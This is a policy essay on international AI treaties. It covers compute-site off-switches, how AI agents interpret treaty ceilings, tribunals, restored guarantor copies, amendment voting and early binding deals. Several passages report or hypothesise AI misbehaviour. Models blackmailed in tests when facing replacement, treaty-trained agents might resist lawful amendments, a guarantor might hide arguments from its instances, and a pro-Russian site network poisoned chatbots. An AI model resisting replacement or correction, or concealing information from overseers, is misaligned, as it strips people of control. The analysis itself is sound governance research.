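*Multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes creating an international organisation while letting states keep the means to act against it. The organisation would hold most of the world's frontier computing power at a few closely monitored sites and develop the most advanced AI there. It would punish violations in steps, withdrawing access first to its best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. Harsher steps would need larger majorities. Member states would separately control remote off-switches for the computers, and a minority of perhaps 30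 per cent of members could use them. As a last resort, a state could attack a site with missiles, so the organisation would build its sites far from towns.

In the five-party example, 30 per cent of the members means any two of them, so C and D could switch off a site that A had captured, without waiting for B. If the rule were 30 per cent of capacity, A or B could use the switches alone. A missile strike would need no vote, so it would remain possible even if A had taken over the organisation and disabled the switches.

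Members could abuse these powers. If any two members can shut down a site, C and D can threaten to do so unless they receive more from the common fund. Requiring three members would make such threats harder, but A, B and one ally could then protect a captured site. The switches would also be an obvious target for hackers, and they depend on secure chip controls that engineers have not yet developed. The states would have to leave most of the world's frontier computing power at a few exposed sites, where a sixth country could also attack it.

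Missiles are a worse safeguard than off-switches because a strike on A's territory could start the war the parties wanted to prevent, possibly a nuclear one. Some parties may have no suitable missiles, and A may doubt that B would risk such a war to protect C. The threat could also make a crisis more dangerous, because if B believes A's AI will soon give A defences against missiles, B has a reason to strike while it still can. This is the preventive motive Fearon described. The organisation could reduce this danger by placing its sites in neutral countries, so that a strike would not hit a rival's territory, but few neutral countries would want to host a target.

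## Who decides what the agreement means, and who can change it?

Suppose the agreement forbids any party to "train an AI system with more than 10²⁵ operations". Party A trains 40 models with 10²⁴ operations each, then joins them so that every question goes to the models best able to answer it. The text leaves open whether to count each model separately, at a tenth of the limit, or all 40 together, at four times the limit.

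A joint guarantor would give all five parties the same answer. If it adds the models together, no party may build such a system, and if it counts them separately, every party may. Its answer could be wrong, but every party would know what the others are allowed to do.

Under distributed refusal, each party's agents work out the answer for themselves. If A's agents count the models separately and B's add them up, A gets its combined system while B's agents refuse to build one. B then faces a stricter ceiling than A, although both signed the same text and neither meant to cheat. If each of the five systems has an independent 80 per cent chance of adding the models up, all five agree only about 33 per cent of the time. Real models would probably agree more often because they tend to share mistakes, as they did in the tests on Colombian law, so agreement among all five would not show that their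 answer is right.

### What treaty law offers

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains general rules for reading treaties. As *Treaty-Following AI* points out, it does not specify who may apply them, so agents could use them to decide what they themselves may do, though their readings would not bind anyone else. For A's 40 models, an agent would consider roughly the following:

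- **Ordinary meaning.** Engineers might call the combined product one system or forty.
- **Context.** The rest of the treaty and any related agreements count. An annex that lists every model separately would help A.
- **Object and purpose.** If the parties wanted to prevent sudden leads in capability, the agent should probably add the models up. If they feared accidents with very large single models, it probably shouldn't.
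- **Effectiveness.** When one reading lets the treaty work and another defeats it, the agent should choose the first. A ceiling that any party can avoid by cutting its system into pieces does very little.
- **Later agreements and practice.** If nobody objected when B combined ten models last year, that helps A.
- **Other international law.** The agent also considers any relevant rules that already bind the parties.
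- **Negotiating records.** If the meaning is still unclear or the result is absurd, the agent may look at these. They might show that B proposed adding up separate models and A refused.

These rules specify which sources an agent should consult, but the sources can support conflicting interpretations. The evidence may also be hard to get. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that the negotiating records of virtually all Council of Europe agreements are inaccessible. Other evidence may be fake. A network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda has published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. Later tests found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33 per cent of the time. A could similarly publish thousands of documents that make it appear that governments have always counted models separately. The parties could limit this risk by having agents accept only authenticated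 records of each government's practice.

Even honest agents with the same evidence might disagree about what the treaty means. The United States has not ratified the Vienna Convention. Its State Department accepts the rules as customary law, but some American courts weigh the elements differently. If the treaty has equally valid texts in several languages, agents may also start from different words. Some legal scholars doubt that language models reliably identify ordinary meaning, because a small change in a prompt can change the answer.

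How an agent reads the agreement also depends on whether it acts like a neutral judge, who looks for the best reading, or like a government's lawyer, who looks for a defensible reading that suits the client. *Treaty-Following AI* says states would be unlikely to deploy agents that gave their interests no weight when several readings were defensible. It suggests that the parties might overlook small differences as a normal part of working together. That seems reasonable for reporting deadlines, but much less so for the ceiling, where a defensible reading gives A four times as much computing power.

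### Special rules and a court

The parties may replace these general rules with their own. The Vienna Convention lets them give a term a special meaning, and they can add instructions for doubtful cases. The contract between firms X and Y, for example, resolves every ambiguity in favour of the stricter reading. Under that rule, all five systems should add up A's models without needing a guarantor to tell them to. The rule would also stop some harmless projects, such as a translation service that joins 40 small models for 40 languages.

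Because AI agents can search very long documents quickly, the parties could write a much more detailed treaty than human officials could use. They could list known loopholes and close each one in advance. But a longer treaty takes longer to negotiate and has more clauses that could conflict, and it will still leave something out.

For the remaining questions, Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest a tribunal of human judges whose decisions all the agents follow. It could rule on hypothetical cases before anyone faces them, so A would know, before spending anything on training its models, whether it may combine them. The tribunal removes much of the guarantor's advantage in consistency, because the parties get one interpreter without giving it power over anybody's data centres or bank accounts.

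Still, whoever interprets the ceiling partly decides how high it is, and the parties may dislike the result. The World Trade Organization's founding agreement reserved a role in interpretation for member states, but the organization's Appellate Body also became an important interpreter. The United States objected and blocked appointments, and by December 2019 the body had too few members to hear appeals. A could likewise block appointments to an AI tribunal unless the treaty provides another way to fill its seats.

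A tribunal may also be too slow for agents that make thousands of decisions a day. They would have to predict its rulings, and five systems could make five different predictions. But on questions about the ceiling, an agent could wait for the ruling.

### Consulting the original guarantor

As a guarantor learns new facts over decades of work, its understanding of the agreement may change. Finnveden and colleagues propose that an institution worried about this keep exact copies of its original AI system and restart some of them whenever a hard case comes up. Twenty years after signing, the parties could restart the version they first approved and ask it about A's 40 models.

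This copy has had no time to drift, but it also has no information about the past twenty years. Someone has to brief it, and its ruling may depend on the briefing. A would describe 40 ordinary products, while B would describe one giant system split into 40 pieces. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest restarting many copies, giving them different summaries with the arguments in different orders, and letting some copies advise on what the others should be told. The copies would then compare their conclusions.

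A majority vote among the copies is good at removing random errors. If each of nine copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of misreading the case, the majority is wrong about once in 1,100 cases. But if the copies' answers follow their briefings, a vote would only count how many briefings each side supplied. In that case, the parties should treat the question as one the original agreement never settled, and decide it themselves.

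Other parts of the guarantor would not need to interpret the agreement. An instance that approves training runs, for example, would only have to predict the restored copies' answers and ask them when unsure. Inspectors could check those predictions against the copies' actual answers, which is easier than checking whether every instance understands the whole agreement. To avoid relying on a single source, the guarantor could have several groups of copies and settle their disagreements before anyone acted on an answer.

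The same method preserves mistakes. If the original system wrongly believed that only single models can be dangerous, all nine copies will believe it too and vote unanimously for A. The copies would also preserve the negotiators' mistakes. Suppose the parties discover after ten years that the amount of computing power used in training is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. The copies can explain what the ceiling on computing power meant when the parties signed, but the parties now have a reason to change it.

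Finnveden and colleagues warn that a stable institution with poorly chosen, inflexible values could be an existential risk, and that it might keep incoherent values stable simply by preventing further inquiry. A guarantor designed only to avoid drift could treat a good argument against the ceiling as a threat and keep its instances from seeing it.

However, the parties can choose what the copies preserve. Finnveden and colleagues include continued democratic decision-making among the goals an AI could preserve, and they note that an institution could prevent revolutions while still letting people change it by voting. The restored copies could likewise protect the procedure for amending the ceiling instead of the ceiling itself. They would then reject a forged amendment and accept a genuine one.

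### Changing the terms

A fixed ceiling on computing loosens over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations in five years would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. MIRI's draft would restrict research to slow this trend, but probably could not stop it. A voting rule that makes amendments difficult would therefore favour whichever party wants a looser ceiling.

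For the five parties, with their 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of capacity, some possible rules work out like this:

| Votes needed | Who can block a change | Who can impose one on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| All five parties | Any party | Nobody |
| Any four parties | Any two parties | Any four, including B, C, D and E against A |
| Parties with 70 per cent of capacity | A, or B with one small party | A and B |
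| Any four parties with 70 per cent of capacity | A, or any two parties | A and any three others |

Unanimity protects C from losing its share of the fund, but it also lets C demand a larger share in return for approving an urgent cut in the ceiling. Voting by capacity prevents this, but it lets A and B drop the agreement together, which the small parties feared from the start. The parties could require unanimity to change the division of the fund and four votes to change the ceiling.

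Under MIRI's draft, humans decide what the agreement means and whether to change it. Its Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and can act only if both agree. Each can also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. The council may invite other countries to join its discussions. MIRI's team argues that the agreement is more flexible if fewer parties have to approve a change. In the example, A and B would form the council, and C, D and E would have no vote.

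A veto can also protect a party from scrutiny. Under MIRI's draft, inspecting a suspected site requires the council's consensus, so a council member could apparently block an inspection of its own site. The United States and China would also each run their own verification, so a blocked inspection would be less serious for them than for a country that relies on the council.

In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the ceiling immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The parties could give a joint guarantor the same limited authority. The guarantor could then act at once on new evidence, but it could not gradually rewrite the treaty, because either A or B could end a change by withholding approval. The treaty should also prevent the guarantor from declaring the same emergency again on day 31.

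An emergency power should probably only be able to lower the ceiling. A mistaken cut would delay lawful projects by 30 days. But if someone suspended the ceiling for 30 days, a party with 100,000 H100 chips could perform about 10²⁶ operations, ten times the ceiling in the example, and nobody could undo the training afterward.

Expiry dates reverse the default, so the terms end unless the parties renew them. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research group Forethought, considers such dates and notes that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years. The signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be, and this provision may have made them willing to sign. But a party that has grown stronger can demand better terms at renewal. If the parties expect this, they may race for a strong position as the date approaches,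 and the agreement may collapse before it expires.

MIRI's team instead wants its agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. One possible test is whether researchers have had years of success in solving alignment problems. Ending the agreement on a condition avoids a race towards a known date, but somebody has to decide whether the condition holds. If that decision requires consensus, either council member can keep the restrictions in place indefinitely.

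### The case for binding deals made early

Forethought argues that some good deals are possible only before the parties understand advanced AI better. A country that already knows it will win has little reason to share, just as an insurer has little reason to cover a house that lightning has already struck. Keeping everything revisable until the parties understand more could therefore rule out some of these deals.

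In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets it take nearly everything. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Both value resources by order of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is therefore only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, which is 100 times the loser's share and one hundredth of the winner's. An even split would give each of them 5,000.

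The stronger side becomes less willing to accept an even split as its chance of winning rises. At 75 per cent, the gamble is worth 1,000 units to it, and it still prefers the split. At 90 per cent, the gamble is worth about 4,000. Above roughly 92 per cent, the gamble is worth more than 5,000, and the stronger side would refuse an even split.

The conclusion depends heavily on how the two sides value resources. At even odds, the gamble is worth an average of 5,000.5 units, so a government that values every unit equally would narrowly reject the split. A government that cares mainly about survival or independence would be much keener on a deal.

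The agreement also depends on a party that later becomes dominant keeping its promise. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the argument, objected that stronger parties have often broken such deals. This is Fearon's commitment problem again. Forethought suggests several remedies, including a jointly built AI enforcer. It is more hopeful than not that a deal could hold, but fairly unsure.

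If enforcement works, the parties may be stuck with a bad deal. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people knew little about share markets and were struggling with very high inflation, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A few insiders became extremely rich. C might similarly sign away its claim to most future AI income because it cannot yet imagine how large that income will be.

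Forethought proposes safeguards, mainly for deals between individuals. One would cap the share of future resources that anyone can commit, perhaps at 10 per cent. Another would let an agreed future AI model cancel a deal that was clearly unwise given what people could have known at the time. Between great powers, the second safeguard could undo the whole agreement. If A pulls ahead, it will have a strong incentive to argue that its promise to share was a mistake from the start, and the model would have to distinguish a real mistake from a bet that A now regrets.

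The five parties have a strong reason to bind themselves early on the fund, but only a weak one on the ceiling. All five are willing to share the fund because they do not yet know who will be rich, and they would lose some of that willingness by waiting. Not knowing which training runs are dangerous does not help them agree on a good ceiling, and they can set a better one as they learn more. They could therefore fix the shares of the fund early, with a minimum income for each party in case they have misjudged the stakes, and leave the ceiling open to amendment.

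### Amending terms that live in separate systems

Distributed refusal has no central copy of the terms to amend. Suppose the parties lawfully raise the ceiling from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, and A orders a run of 5 × 10²⁵. Agents that learned the old limit in training may refuse. A can retrain them, but the parties wanted agents that would not help a government secretly remove their treaty training, and such agents may also refuse to help with a lawful update. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite tests in which some models resorted to blackmail when facing replacement. These tests don't show how often a treaty-following agent would resist an amendment, but they are a reason to check for such resistance before the parties need an amendment.

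The agents could instead look up the current terms in a shared record and accept an amendment only if it carries the required digital signatures, so the parties would not have to retrain anything. But if every party must sign and C's government falls without handing over its signing key, nobody can amend the treaty, so the parties need a way to replace lost keys. Attackers would also have a strong reason to target the shared record, because one forged amendment could remove the ceiling in all five countries at once.

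How the agents store the terms also affects who has a veto in practice. If the other four parties outvote A to change the terms, and A's agents learned the old ones in training, A has to retrain them and can refuse. Every party can then veto changes to its own agents, whatever the treaty's voting rule. If the agents instead consult a shared record, they would apply the new terms against A's wishes, as a joint guarantor would, unless A cut off their access to the record.

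Separate systems can also loosen the terms without any amendment. Suppose A updates its agents six times a year, and each new version permits combined systems 3 per cent larger than the previous version did. No single update looks suspicious, but after five years A's agents permit systems 2.4 times as large. B may notice and relax its own agents to keep up. Since later practice counts in interpreting a treaty, the looser reading could eventually become the accepted one.

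*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the recorded decisions of many agents might keep interpretation stable, and that a treaty could require agents to follow each other's practice. This works if most agents started with a sound reading. But A has the most agents and would produce the largest share of the record, so drift in A's agents could change how the others interpret the treaty. Counting each party's practice equally would reduce A's influence.

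Inspectors could catch gradual drift by comparing each new version with the one they first approved, rather than with the previous version. They could keep a secret set of borderline cases, including one like A's 40 models, and test every version on the same cases. If the answers change when the parties haven't amended the agreement, A should have to explain why before it deploys the update.
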